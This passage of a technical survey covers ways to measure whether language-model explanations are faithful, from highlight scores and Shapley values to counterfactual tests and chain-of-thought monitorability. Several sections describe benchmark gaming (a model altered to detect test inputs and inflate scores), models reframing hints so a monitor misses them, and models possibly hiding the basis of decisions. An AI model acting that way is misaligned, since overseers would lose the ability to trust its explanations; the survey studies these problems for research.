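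No fixed score marks a highlight as complete, either. The exact list for comment B, "immigrant" and "silly", has a comprehensiveness score of only 0.306, because the classifier was less confident about that comment. An incomplete highlight of comment A scores twice as high. You can use the scores to rank highlights of the same length for the same text, but not to tell whether a highlight is complete. The lengths must match because highlighting the whole comment scores as well as highlighting only the three words that matter.

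DeYoung and colleagues describe measuring faithfulness as an open question and offer the two scores as a starting point.

### Two correct lists for one decision

Even someone who knows exactly how a program works may not be able to give a single list of the features it relied on. Camburu's thesis illustrates this with a rule for rating film reviews. The rule looks for "very good" (0.9), then "nice" (0.7), then "good" (0.6), and otherwise returns 0. In one example from the thesis, the rule gives 0.9 to "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good".

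One way to list the features is to look for a minimal sufficient subset. This is a set of words that produces the same output by itself, but a different output if any word is removed. In this review, the subset is "very" and "good".

Shapley values give a different result. The three words are added one at a time, starting from none, in each of the six possible orders. A word's Shapley value is the average amount the rating rises when that word is added.

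| Order of adding | Rise from "nice" | Rise from "very" | Rise from "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| nice, good, very | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| good, nice, very | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| good, very, nice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.117 | 0.417 |

"Nice" comes out about three times as important as "very". Yet the program stopped at "very good" and never looked for "nice".

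Camburu explains that the two methods describe different things. A minimal sufficient subset describes what the program used on this review. Shapley values describe how it behaves on the review and all its shortened versions. In most of those versions, "very good" is no longer intact and "nice" may decide the rating. Both descriptions are correct, and Camburu leaves the choice to the people who need the explanation. Camburu also criticizes researchers for comparing how well the two kinds of method recover "the" important features without mentioning that they have different targets.

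Two comments can have the same Shapley values even if the classifier relied on their words in different ways. Suppose we calculate Shapley values for the labels of an abuse classifier, counting "abusive" as 1 and "not abusive" as 0. In comment A, "idiot" and "moron" get 0.5 each. In comment B, "immigrant" and "silly" also get 0.5 each. Either insult alone would have been enough for the classifier to label comment A abusive, but it labelled comment B abusive only because both words were present. Someone who sees only the values might therefore advise the writer of comment A to take out one insult, which wouldn't change the label.

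Minimal sufficient subsets distinguish comment A from comment B. Comment A has two such subsets for its label, "idiot" and "moron", while comment B has one subset containing both of its words. But many methods return only one subset, so an explanation of comment A would show one insult and not the other. One of these methods, L2X, also requires the user to set the number of words in advance and uses the same number for every text.

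Minimal subsets also omit features whose effects cancel out. Camburu imagines a program that rates beer by adding up a score for each aspect. On "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", it adds 1 for appearance and 0.6 for smell, subtracts 0.6 for taste, and returns 1. "Amazing appearance" alone produces the same rating, so the minimal subset contains only those words, although the program used all three aspects. The Shapley values include the other two aspects, but they give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" 0.03 even though the program treats those aspects alike.

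The choice of which output to explain matters as much as the choice of method. "Immigrant" belongs on the list if we want to explain comment A's exact score of 5.5, because all three weighted words are needed to produce that number, but not if we want to explain the label. People who disagree about whether an explanation of comment A must mention "immigrant" may be explaining different outputs.

### Short highlights and leftover words

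Designers of highlight systems have had a version of this dispute since 2016, when Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola jointly trained one network to select words and another to make a prediction from them, with a penalty on the number of words selected. On comment A, that penalty encourages the first network to select only "idiot".

Short highlights are quick to read, and they can also make a model's faults easier to notice. Camburu describes a model that has learned to treat the word "bottle" as a sign of a positive review. If the highlight contains "bottle" along with "delicious" and "refreshing", readers will assume that the model relied on the ordinary praise, but if it contains only "bottle", they will notice the fault.

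The objection is that a short highlight may omit much of the evidence. In 2019, Yu and others asked whether a highlight contains all the features needed for the prediction, and DeYoung and colleagues based their comprehensiveness score on that idea. Carton and others had made a similar demand in 2018 in work on personal attacks. For example, if a moderator sees only "idiot" highlighted in comment A, she might tell the writer to remove that word, but the classifier would flag the edited comment again because of "moron".

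Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, put both demands into the training of a system that highlights whole sentences. The system makes one prediction from the selected sentences and another from the rest. Over a set of texts, the reward is

$$R = N_{\text{selected}} - N_{\text{rest}} - \left|\,\text{share of sentences selected} - \lambda\,\right|,$$

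where each $N$ is the number of predictions that match the original one. The system thus gains when the selected sentences reproduce the label and loses when the leftovers do. The last term penalizes it for selecting more or less than the share $\lambda$, which the researchers choose. So the demand for completeness operates within a limit on length, and evidence that needs more room than $\lambda$ allows puts the terms of the reward in conflict.

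On film reviews and a reading-comprehension dataset, the reward brought the highlights up to one point closer to human ones on F1, which combines precision and recall. It didn't help on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against documents. Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is because a FEVER claim can have several alternative pieces of evidence, which makes it unclear what a complete selection would be. As in the example of the two insults, a selected sentence can be a good reason for a label while an unselected one supports the same label.

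Some systems first select words from a text, then predict its label from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues call these highlights faithful by construction. This is true of the predictor, which can't use words it never received. But the selector reads the whole text, so its choice of highlights can depend on words it leaves out.

Suppose someone rebuilds the abuse classifier as a selector and a predictor. The selector always passes on "idiot" and "moron", but passes on "silly" only if the comment also contains "immigrant". The predictor outputs "abusive" if it receives any words. This system gives every comment the same label as the original classifier. For comment B, the highlight is "silly", which is exactly what the predictor received. But the selector passed on "silly" only because the comment also contains "immigrant", and the highlight doesn't show that.

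Jacovi and Goldberg raised this objection in their follow-up paper. People assume a highlight shows the information the model used to reach its decision, but a selector may in effect have decided already and then picked words to match. Jacovi and Goldberg call such highlights socially misaligned, meaning that they convey a different kind of information than people expect.

Camburu shows that training does not rule this out. A selector and predictor could learn a code in which "very" stands for "very good", so that the system selects "very" and returns a top rating even though "good" was essential. As a quick check, the thesis proposes running the whole system again on the highlight alone. For comment B, the selector would receive "silly" and pass nothing to the predictor, and the label would change to "not abusive", exposing the omission. Checking that a highlight contains no unnecessary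 words takes far more computation, since any of its subsets might be sufficient.

### Texts with words missing

Most of these measurements require the model to classify a text with words missing. The abuse classifier handles any text, because we defined it to ignore everything except four words. But a neural network is trained on complete reviews and comments, and its response to "idiot moron" or to a page of blanks may have little to do with how it classifies normal prose.

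*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure how much a word matters, a researcher replaces it with a special marker for a missing word and compares the model's confidence before and after. The marker never appeared in the model's training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random initial weights. The researcher nevertheless uses that output as the baseline for every word's importance.

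Hase and colleagues accept that, for one particular trained model, the missing word caused the change in confidence. They object that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and a score that depends partly on random starting weights doesn't do that. They call these scores socially misaligned too, using Jacovi and Goldberg's term.

Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts as well. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words.

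Retraining adds little work for someone who is building a new classifier. But the resulting explanations describe the retrained model, so they don't help an auditor examine one that a company already uses. The copies could also teach the model something undesirable. If comment A were in the training data with the label "abusive", one of its copies might consist of the first seven words, "As an immigrant I say only an", which would also be labeled "abusive".

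Hase and colleagues also tested how well various methods find the highlights with the best scores when each method is given the same amount of computation. LIME and other popular methods did not consistently beat a random search. Only their own new search procedure did, and its comprehensiveness scores were up to 17 points better than the next best method's. A standard highlight may therefore omit influential words because the method failed to find them.

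Scores based on a model's behavior on damaged texts are also easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) inflates the ERASER scores by adding a procedure that detects which part of the test an input comes from. For example, someone could alter the abuse classifier so that it treats complete comments exactly as before but answers "not abusive" whenever words are missing. Any highlight of an abusive comment would then seem to contain words the classifier needed.

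One of the paper's experiments uses Evidence Inference, a dataset of articles about medical trials. The manipulation left the model's F1 score on the task at 58.2 but raised the comprehensiveness score from 0.13 to 0.61 for highlights based on the model's attention weights, and from 0.05 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. The manipulated model's random highlights scored far higher than the ordinary model's LIME highlights, which reached 0.16.

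Scores can also change when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a legal language model on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to predict which articles of the human rights convention a state had allegedly violated. They also trained a version with an added penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty pushes apart the model's internal representations of antonyms that describe how warm or competent someone seems.

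They ranked the words with SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. Then they kept only the top 1, 5 or 10 percent of the input, replaced everything else with blanks, and measured how far the predicted probability moved. These are the sufficiency scores, where lower is better:

| Share of the input kept | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
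| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The penalty had little effect on the model's performance, disparities between groups or comprehensiveness scores. Its effect on sufficiency was the same when El Kacemi and colleagues paired the words at random, so that effect had nothing to do with stereotypes. They conclude that the penalty made the explanations less faithful without making the model fairer, and that auditors shouldn't use either faithfulness or fairness as a sign of the other.

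The conclusion about fairness is better supported than the one about faithfulness. If the top-ranked words determined the prediction, keeping more of them should bring it closer to the original. With ordinary training, keeping ten times as many words made almost no difference, and with the penalty it made the score worse. At least 90 percent of the input was blank each time, so the scores may mainly show how the two versions of the model react to blanks. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that measurements without blanks are needed to tell whether the model's reasoning changed.

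Deletion can mislead even when the model is a simple program. In another of Camburu's examples, a program rates only the smell of a beer, and connects each opinion in the review to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" it returns −0.3 because of "peculiar". But when a method deletes "Tastes", the program connects "horrible" to the smell. As a result, the Shapley value of "Tastes" is twice as large as that of "peculiar", although the program's rating doesn't depend on the taste.

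### Words that act together

A list of single words can be complete and still fail to explain a decision that depended on how the words combine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a model that checks a claim about someone called Rodney against a piece of evidence. The name matters because it occurs in both texts, but highlighting it doesn't show that the model matched the two occurrences.

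In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared highlights of single words with highlights of word pairs and phrase pairs, where each pair takes one member from each of the two input texts. They tested two fairly small models on natural language inference and fact-checking. They adjusted the highlights so that each kind covered the same number of distinct words, because a pair of phrases contains more words than a single-word highlight. They then counted how often the predicted label changed when the model saw only the highlighted words, or everything except them.

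The most faithful kind of highlight depends on the score used. Single words did best on comprehensiveness, while phrase pairs did best on sufficiency and were the most helpful to a second model that had to predict the first model's labels. A plausible reason is that a phrase keeps neighboring words together, so the remaining fragment still makes sense, whereas a ranking of single words can pick the strongest ones from anywhere in the text.

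### Human highlights as an answer key

Comparing a model's highlights with passages that people have marked doesn't show which features the model used, because people mark evidence for the label. About 80 percent of the court judgments, for example, were too long for the model, so El Kacemi and colleagues gave it only the beginning and the end of each. A lawyer might mark a passage in the middle, which the model never saw, as the strongest evidence of a violation.

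Human highlights often omit some of the evidence for a label, because annotators usually stop once they have marked enough to justify it. DeYoung and colleagues found that the existing highlights for film reviews, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and medical trials were not necessarily exhaustive, and had people mark some or all of the test texts again. Without these additions, a comparison would count a model's highlight as wrong for including good evidence that the original annotators had skipped.

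Low agreement between a model's highlights and human ones is hard to interpret. Atanasova and colleagues note that models trained without human examples produce highlights that overlap little with human ones, and that these models' highlights may reveal misleading patterns the models have learned.

### Checking an explanation against other texts

Researchers can avoid damaged texts by treating an explanation as a rule and testing it on other complete inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, do this with two measures. For the one they call consistency, they take all the inputs that receive the same explanation and ask how many have the same label. For the other, they take all the inputs to which an explanation applies, including those that received a different one. Let $f(x)$ be the label of input $x$, and $C_x$ the set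 of inputs to which its explanation applies. The measure is

$$m(x) = \Pr_{x' \in C_x}\left(f(x') = f(x)\right),$$

the share of those inputs that have the same label as $x$. They call it sufficiency, but it differs from the ERASER score of that name because it involves neither fragments nor confidence. "Agreement rate" would be a less confusing term.

Suppose that 12 of 100 comments containing "silly" are labeled "abusive", because they also contain an insult or "immigrant". The explanation that comment B contains "silly" then has an agreement rate of 0.12, which shows that something is missing. Adding "immigrant" to the explanation raises the rate to 1. For comment A, the explanation that it contains "idiot" already has a rate of 1, although it omits "moron" and "immigrant". The omission that misleads the moderator about comment B therefore lowers the rate, while the omissions in the explanation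 of comment A do not.

The result depends on which texts the researcher uses. On a forum where nearly everyone who writes "silly" also mentions being an immigrant, "silly" alone would have a high agreement rate, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Dasgupta and colleagues consider this appropriate. In their example, an explanation of an animal classifier can ignore marsupials if people use the system in North America, but not in Australia. They accept that researchers may have to measure faithfulness again whenever a system moves to a new setting.

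An explanation also has to apply to more than one input. Quoting all of comment B as the reason for its label would give a perfect agreement rate, because the rule would cover no other comment. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that nobody can verify an explanation method from its outputs alone unless its explanations are general enough to recur.

Methods that assign weights to words raise a different problem, because it isn't clear which other texts a set of weights is supposed to cover. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore assess LIME and SHAP only for consistency. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its weights add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two texts with the same weights must have the same output. LIME doesn't guarantee this. SHAP's consistency means only that a reader could recover the output from the weights. It doesn't answer Camburu's question of which list of features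 is the right one.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

A language model can also write its own test case. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families classify a text and then edit it as little as possible so that their own label would change. Each model then classified its edited text. The researchers call the share of successful edits faithfulness, though "flip rate" describes it better. These are the rates for some of the models with the plainest prompt:

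| Model | Film reviews | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| LLaMA 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| LLaMA 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across all the settings, each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Kalyvas and colleagues infer that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. As support, they report that larger models' edits fall more often on words that people had marked as evidence.

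But a model may succeed without using any information about itself. Any competent writer can turn a negative review into a positive one, and any competent classifier will then change its label. Mayne and colleagues tested for such general knowledge by swapping explanations between models, and found that most of the benefit remained. Kalyvas and colleagues report no such swap, so the rise with model size could come from better writing and better classification. The very low rate for the smallest LLaMA model is also ambiguous. The model changed about half of each review and still got the same label, as we would expect if it labelled almost all reviews positive or almost all negative.

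In another version of the experiment, the model first lists the words that caused its label and may then edit only those. This comes close to testing a highlight written by the model itself, because a failed edit suggests that the listed words weren't enough. For Qwen 72B on film reviews, the flip rate fell from 94.0 percent with the plain prompt to 82.9 percent. The paper concludes that listing the words first makes the edits look more human but reduces faithfulness. The results in its table are more mixed. The flip rate was higher than with the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and it fell consistently only for the three largest Qwen models.

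Even a successful edit identifies only one change that is enough to flip the label. A model could flip the label of comment A by replacing both insults, which would not show whether "immigrant" also affected it. It could flip the label of comment B by replacing only "silly" with "unconvincing". The edit would count as faithful because the abuse classifier would then label the comment "not abusive". The writer would learn that she should have chosen a milder word, but not that calling herself an immigrant had counted against her.

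## Whether counting mentions rewards accuracy or length

If an explanation must mention every feature the model used, the easiest way to comply is to repeat the whole input. Suppose the abuse classifier labels comment B "abusive" and prints the full comment, "As an immigrant I find this silly", as its explanation. This passes the counterfactual test, which checks whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the label, because it contains "immigrant". But the writer learns nothing about the decision from reading her own words.

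Atanasova and colleagues accepted that an explanation copying the input would pass the counterfactual test, but in 2024 Siegel and colleagues argued that this exposes a defect in the test. An explanation is informative only if it mentions the features that mattered and leaves out those that didn't. The test covers only insertions that changed the label, so it doesn't penalize a model for also mentioning words that had no effect.

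The defect distorted results for real models. Siegel and colleagues showed Llama 2 models 20 solved examples with human-written explanations, then inserted random adjectives and adverbs into new inputs. These are the results for the largest model, which gave its label before its explanation:

| Dataset | Decisive insertions that the explanation omits | Correlation between mention and effect |
|---|---|---|
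| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with five options, the model did best on the counterfactual test and worst on the correlation. Its explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most of the inserted words whether or not those words mattered. The model probably picked up this habit from the human-written examples, which justify the right option and refute the wrong ones.

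### A perfect score with no information

In 2025, Siegel and colleagues gave a formal proof of this objection. Let $I$ be 1 if an insertion changes the label and 0 if it doesn't, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. They call a metric "α-gameable" if some model can score α on it even though $M$ and $I$ are statistically independent, so that a mention doesn't help predict whether the word changed the label.

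The proof uses a model that picks its labels at random and repeats its input as the explanation. The label sometimes changes after an insertion, purely by chance. The explanation always contains the inserted word, so

$$\Pr(M = 1 \mid I = 1) = 1.$$

This is the highest possible score on the counterfactual test, and the model gets it on any dataset.

This problem doesn't depend on the labels being random. An accurate classifier that quoted its input as its explanation would get the same perfect score for equally uninformative explanations, because they would always mention the inserted word, whether or not it affected the label.

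### Comparing mentions with effects

To close the loophole, researchers have to check whether explanations mention influential words more often than words without influence. The correlational counterfactual test, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this in two steps. It first measures the effect of each insertion by the total variation distance between the label probabilities before and after it. If these are $P$ and $Q$, the distance is

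$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y \left| P(y) - Q(y) \right|,$$

where the sum runs over the possible labels $y$. With two labels, the distance is just the change in the probability of either one. The test score is then the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and $M$. It ranges from −1 to 1, and it is positive if explanations tend to mention the words with larger effects.

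The distance also measures effects that don't change the label, which the counterfactual test ignores. Inserting "As an immigrant" before "I find this silly" raises the abuse classifier's probability from 0.450 to 0.574, a distance of 0.124. Inserting "and a moron" into "Only an idiot would believe this" raises it from 0.881 to 0.993, a distance of 0.112. The effects are nearly equal, but the counterfactual test counts only the first, because the second comment was already labeled "abusive".

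The correlational test requires label probabilities, which companies don't always reveal for their models. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed the phi-CCT, which replaces the distance with $I$ and correlates two yes-or-no variables. The phi-CCT again misses effects that don't change the label, but such effects were rare in their experiments. It accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the scores of the full correlational test, while the counterfactual test accounted for 9 percent.

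Neither correlational test rewards copying. When mentions are independent of effects, the expected correlation is zero. (If every explanation mentions the inserted word, the correlation is strictly undefined, and researchers treat it as zero.)

### A mention as a guess about what mattered

Siegel and colleagues also suggest treating explanations as a classifier, where mentioning the inserted word counts as predicting that it changed the label, and omitting it counts as predicting that it made no difference. The true-positive rate is the share of insertions that changed the label and were mentioned, out of all those that changed it, which is what the counterfactual test measures. The false-positive rate is the share of the other insertions that were mentioned.

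An invented example shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose that 14 of 1,000 insertions change the label. This matches the 1.4 percent of ComVE insertions that changed the label given by Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the larger models in the 2025 study. We ask a model for concise explanations of all 1,000 cases and then for long ones.

| | Concise | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive insertions mentioned | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
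| Other insertions mentioned | 49 of 986 | 394 of 986 |
| True-positive rate (the counterfactual test) | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| phi-CCT | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| True-positive rate minus false-positive rate | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The long explanations do far better on the counterfactual test, but the concise ones do twice as well on the phi-CCT. The difference between the two rates is almost the same for both kinds of explanation.

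The phi-CCT favors the concise explanations because their mentions are more reliable. They mention 56 inserted words, of which 7, or one in eight, were decisive. The long explanations mention 406, and only about one in 34 was decisive. With $k$ as the ratio of decisive insertions to the others, and TPR and FPR as the two rates,

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k \cdot \text{TPR} + \text{FPR})\,(k(1 - \text{TPR}) + 1 - \text{FPR})}}.$$

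In the example, $k$ is 14/986, or about 0.014. When $k$ is this small, false positives lower the score much more than omissions do. If half of the insertions had changed the label and both rates had stayed the same, the phi-CCT would be 0.50 for the concise explanations and 0.47 for the long ones. So most of the gap in the table arises because so few insertions were decisive, which depends largely on the words the researchers chose to insert.

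An auditor with time to check every mention might reasonably prefer the long explanations, because they miss two decisive words while the concise ones miss seven. Someone who reads one explanation and trusts every mention would do better with a concise one.

Siegel and colleagues designed F-AUROC to avoid rewarding explanations for being short or long. They ask a model for explanations at several lengths and plot each length as a point, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. They add the corners (0, 0), for an explanation that mentions nothing, (1, 1), for one that mentions everything, and (1, 0). F-AUROC is the area of the smallest convex shape that contains all these points. It is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about which words are decisive, and 1 if the explanations at some length mention every decisive word and no others.

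In the invented example, either length alone gives an area of 0.73, and both together give 0.81. The model scores higher with both because it can be selective or thorough on request. The calculation doesn't use $k$, so the score doesn't depend on how often the insertions change the label.

### Longer and shorter explanations from 75 models

The 2025 study applied these scores to 75 models from 13 families. Of these, 34 were pretrained models, which only continue a text, and 41 were instruction-tuned models, which follow requests. Siegel and colleagues made 20,000 insertions for each of e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, after another model had discarded the 95 percent of candidates that sounded least natural. They asked the instruction-tuned models for explanations that were "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive", or gave no instruction about length.

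One e-SNLI input describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, followed by the statement "An older man is outdoors". Qwen 2.5 72B was almost certain that the text didn't establish whether he was, and explained that he could be sweeping inside. Adding "greyish" before "building" made the model 94 percent sure that the man was outdoors. Its new explanation didn't mention "greyish" and used the same fact to support the opposite conclusion, saying that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

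Both correlational scores were higher when the researchers asked this model for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones, as in the invented example. The difference was largest on ComVE, where decisive insertions were rarest. Across the study, instruction tuning made length easier to control, but it didn't clearly make models better at distinguishing decisive words from others at a given length.

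The human-written examples affected the scores in the same way. On e-SNLI and ComVE, they are shorter than the models' own explanations, and models that imitated them mentioned fewer inserted words of both kinds. On ECQA, they are longer, and models that imitated them mentioned more of both kinds. A difference in correlation between two models or two datasets can therefore partly reflect how much the annotators wrote.

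All the scores rose with accuracy on the original tasks, F-AUROC most consistently. Within each model family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC than smaller ones. A model can't raise its F-AUROC by mentioning more words indiscriminately, so this is evidence that the trend isn't just due to larger models writing more.

However, Siegel and colleagues warn against extending the trend to cases where a model has reason to hide the basis of its decision. On commonsense tasks, the reasoning that people find most plausible usually also leads to the right answer, so a capable model that has learned to write plausible explanations may correctly describe the basis of its decision without any special access to it. The researchers suggest testing models on tasks where full accuracy requires a feature that the instructions tell them to ignore. They also worry that a model trained on both these scores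 and human approval might learn to be faithful except where people would object to its reasons.

### What counts as a mention

All of these scores depend on a method for detecting whether an explanation mentions a word. Siegel and colleagues look for the inserted word anywhere in the explanation, ignoring capital letters, and also compare word stems, so that "joyously" can match "joyous". This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it would wrongly find "red" inside "covered" and miss "immigrant" in an explanation that says the writer "comes from another country".

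Word matching also counts denials as mentions, such as "The writer's being an immigrant played no part," even though the opposite is true of comment B. Siegel and colleagues tried using a language model to recognize such cases, but kept to word matching because early results suggested that the model would introduce errors of its own.

The hint test has the same problem. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took the 10,276 chains of thought from his hint experiment and compared three ways of deciding which ones acknowledge the hint:

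| Method | Chains counted as acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|
| 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same patterns, then a vote by three language models where no pattern matches | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge | 69.7% |

Young's breakdown by type of hint averages about 82 percent, which doesn't match the 74.4 percent for patterns alone. The comparison between the other two methods doesn't have this problem.

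These two methods disagree most about chains that name the professor without citing his opinion as a reason. With the professor hint, there were 883 chains that only the combined method accepted and 2 that only Claude accepted.

The three voting models were supposed to be as strict as Claude. Young explains in *Lie to Me* that all four models received the same prompt, which asked whether the answer depended on the hint. But the voting models never saw a chain of thought in which a pattern had already matched a mention of the professor.

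Young considers both standards defensible. The stricter one suits readers who want to know why the model answered as it did, but asking a stricter question doesn't guarantee better judgments. With metadata tags, Claude was the more lenient of the two, and accepted a chain that described an answer only as fitting "the expected format", from which few readers would guess that a tag had revealed the answer.

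The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 with the combined method, at 98.9 percent, and seventh with Claude, at 68.3 percent. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Young had no human labels for these chains, so he can't say which ranking is more accurate. He recommends that researchers use at least two methods and report the range. That would show how much a figure depends on the judge, though two methods could still share a bias.

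### Asking a model to remove its own reasons

A different way to avoid judging mentions is to have the model apply its explanation to the text. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, did this with film reviews and three other tasks. They asked models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families for three kinds of explanation:

- In a counterfactual explanation, the model edits the review so that its sentiment becomes the opposite.
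- In a feature attribution, the model lists the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment. The researchers then replace these words with a marker for missing text.
- In a redaction, the model replaces the words with the marker itself.

The model then classifies the altered review in a new session, where it can't see the earlier request and may answer "unknown". An edited review passes if it gets the opposite label, and a review with missing words passes if the model can no longer classify it. Madsen and colleagues used only reviews that the model had classified correctly at first. Otherwise, a model that mistook a positive review for a negative one could pass without changing anything when asked to make the review negative.

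On film reviews, edits were the most faithful explanations for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and redactions for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the kind of explanation, so users shouldn't trust such explanations in general.

These tests have the same weakness as the counterfactual test, because a model can pass by removing everything. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that redacting a whole review would be faithful but of little use to people, and say they didn't see models do it. Their prompt for edits asks for as few changes as possible, but the test doesn't enforce this, so a completely new review with the opposite sentiment would also pass.

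Researchers can limit the problem by fixing the length in advance. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three small models to classify food recalls and excerpts from film reviews, and then to name the most important phrases, as many as human annotators had marked. The phrases often agreed with the human ones but didn't fully describe the basis of the model's decision. A fixed number stops a model from passing by naming everything, but if people marked one phrase and the model relied on three, it has to leave two out.

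*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts the editing test to written explanations. The model classifies an input with its explanation as supporting text, then changes the explanation just enough to justify another label. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to that label when given the new version. But a model could pass by following whatever text it receives. Changing "it calls the post silly" to "it calls the post thoughtful" might well flip the label of comment B, even though neither version mentions "immigrant".

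### Training models to reason briefly

Longer explanations can mention more, so shorter ones might hide more. This matters in practice because long chains of thought are slow and expensive, and developers train models to shorten them. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this training on three open-weight models with four to eight billion parameters.

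They trained the models on competition mathematics with three methods. The first cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed limit. The second puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes deviations from it, and they tested three targets. The third rewards correct responses for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. This makes five settings for each model, or 15 in all.

They measured faithfulness by simulatability gain, how much the chain helps another model predict answers to similar inputs. The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. For example, with target lengths, Olmo3-7B's chains became about 70 percent shorter, and its gain fell from 38.4 to around 21 percent. But Qwen3-8B's gain rose from 29.8 to 33.1 percent when the relative reward cut its chains by 65 percent.

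Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the losses to answers that had become less consistent, which lowers the maximum gain any explanation could reach. The change in gain correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (a rank correlation of 0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

Their clearest example is the diabetes dataset. The original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99 percent of the others, and its chains named glucose as the deciding factor. In one setting, the trained model still named raised glucose as the main risk, but it answered "yes" in about half of its attempts for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its gain fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent. Omission is an unlikely cause of this drop, because the chains named the same feature as before, while the decisions had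 become less regular.

However, the chains lost some information. When the model's answers to the two similar inputs differed, its original chain already made predictions slightly worse than they were with no chain. After training, predictions were a further 3 to 8 points worse in 10 of the 15 settings.

The researchers also tested whether a monitor reading only the chain could detect an outside influence on the answer. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and missed influences. When the influence was the user's own opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version. It takes only one sentence to say that the user's politics affected an answer, and even very short chains usually kept that sentence.

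The results on medical questions were less reassuring. The researchers added a sentence suggesting a wrong answer, for instance by saying that most colleagues favored it. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three at the shortest target length, 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), lost more than 0.2. Among Qwen3-8B's responses with the suggested answer, the share that the monitor classified as ignoring the suggestion rose from 6 to 40 percent.

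Qwen3-4B often still mentioned the suggestion but described it differently. The share of responses that presented it as mere confirmation of a medical argument rose from 11 to 37 percent. In some chains, for example, the model wrote that colleagues "correctly identify" the answer. Word matching would count these chains as mentioning the influence, although a reader would think the suggestion had made no difference.

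The absolute length of a chain didn't predict these losses well. At the shortest target length, Olmo3-7B wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B after training with a fixed limit, but it scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. The score depended more on how far training had shortened a model's chains from their original length.

### Training models to mention influences

Developers can also train for disclosure directly. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for writing chains of thought that help a second model predict its answers to altered inputs. With models of up to 235 billion parameters, this raised a monitor's accuracy by 35 points when the alteration was a cue such as a hint, but by only 2 points for ordinary alterations. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues against an answer, so the models hadn't learned to report what influenced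 them in general.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, based their reward on the phi-CCT. After each insertion, the model earns 1 if it mentions a word that changed its label or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. They had half of the training insertions change the label, because a model could otherwise earn a high reward by never mentioning anything.

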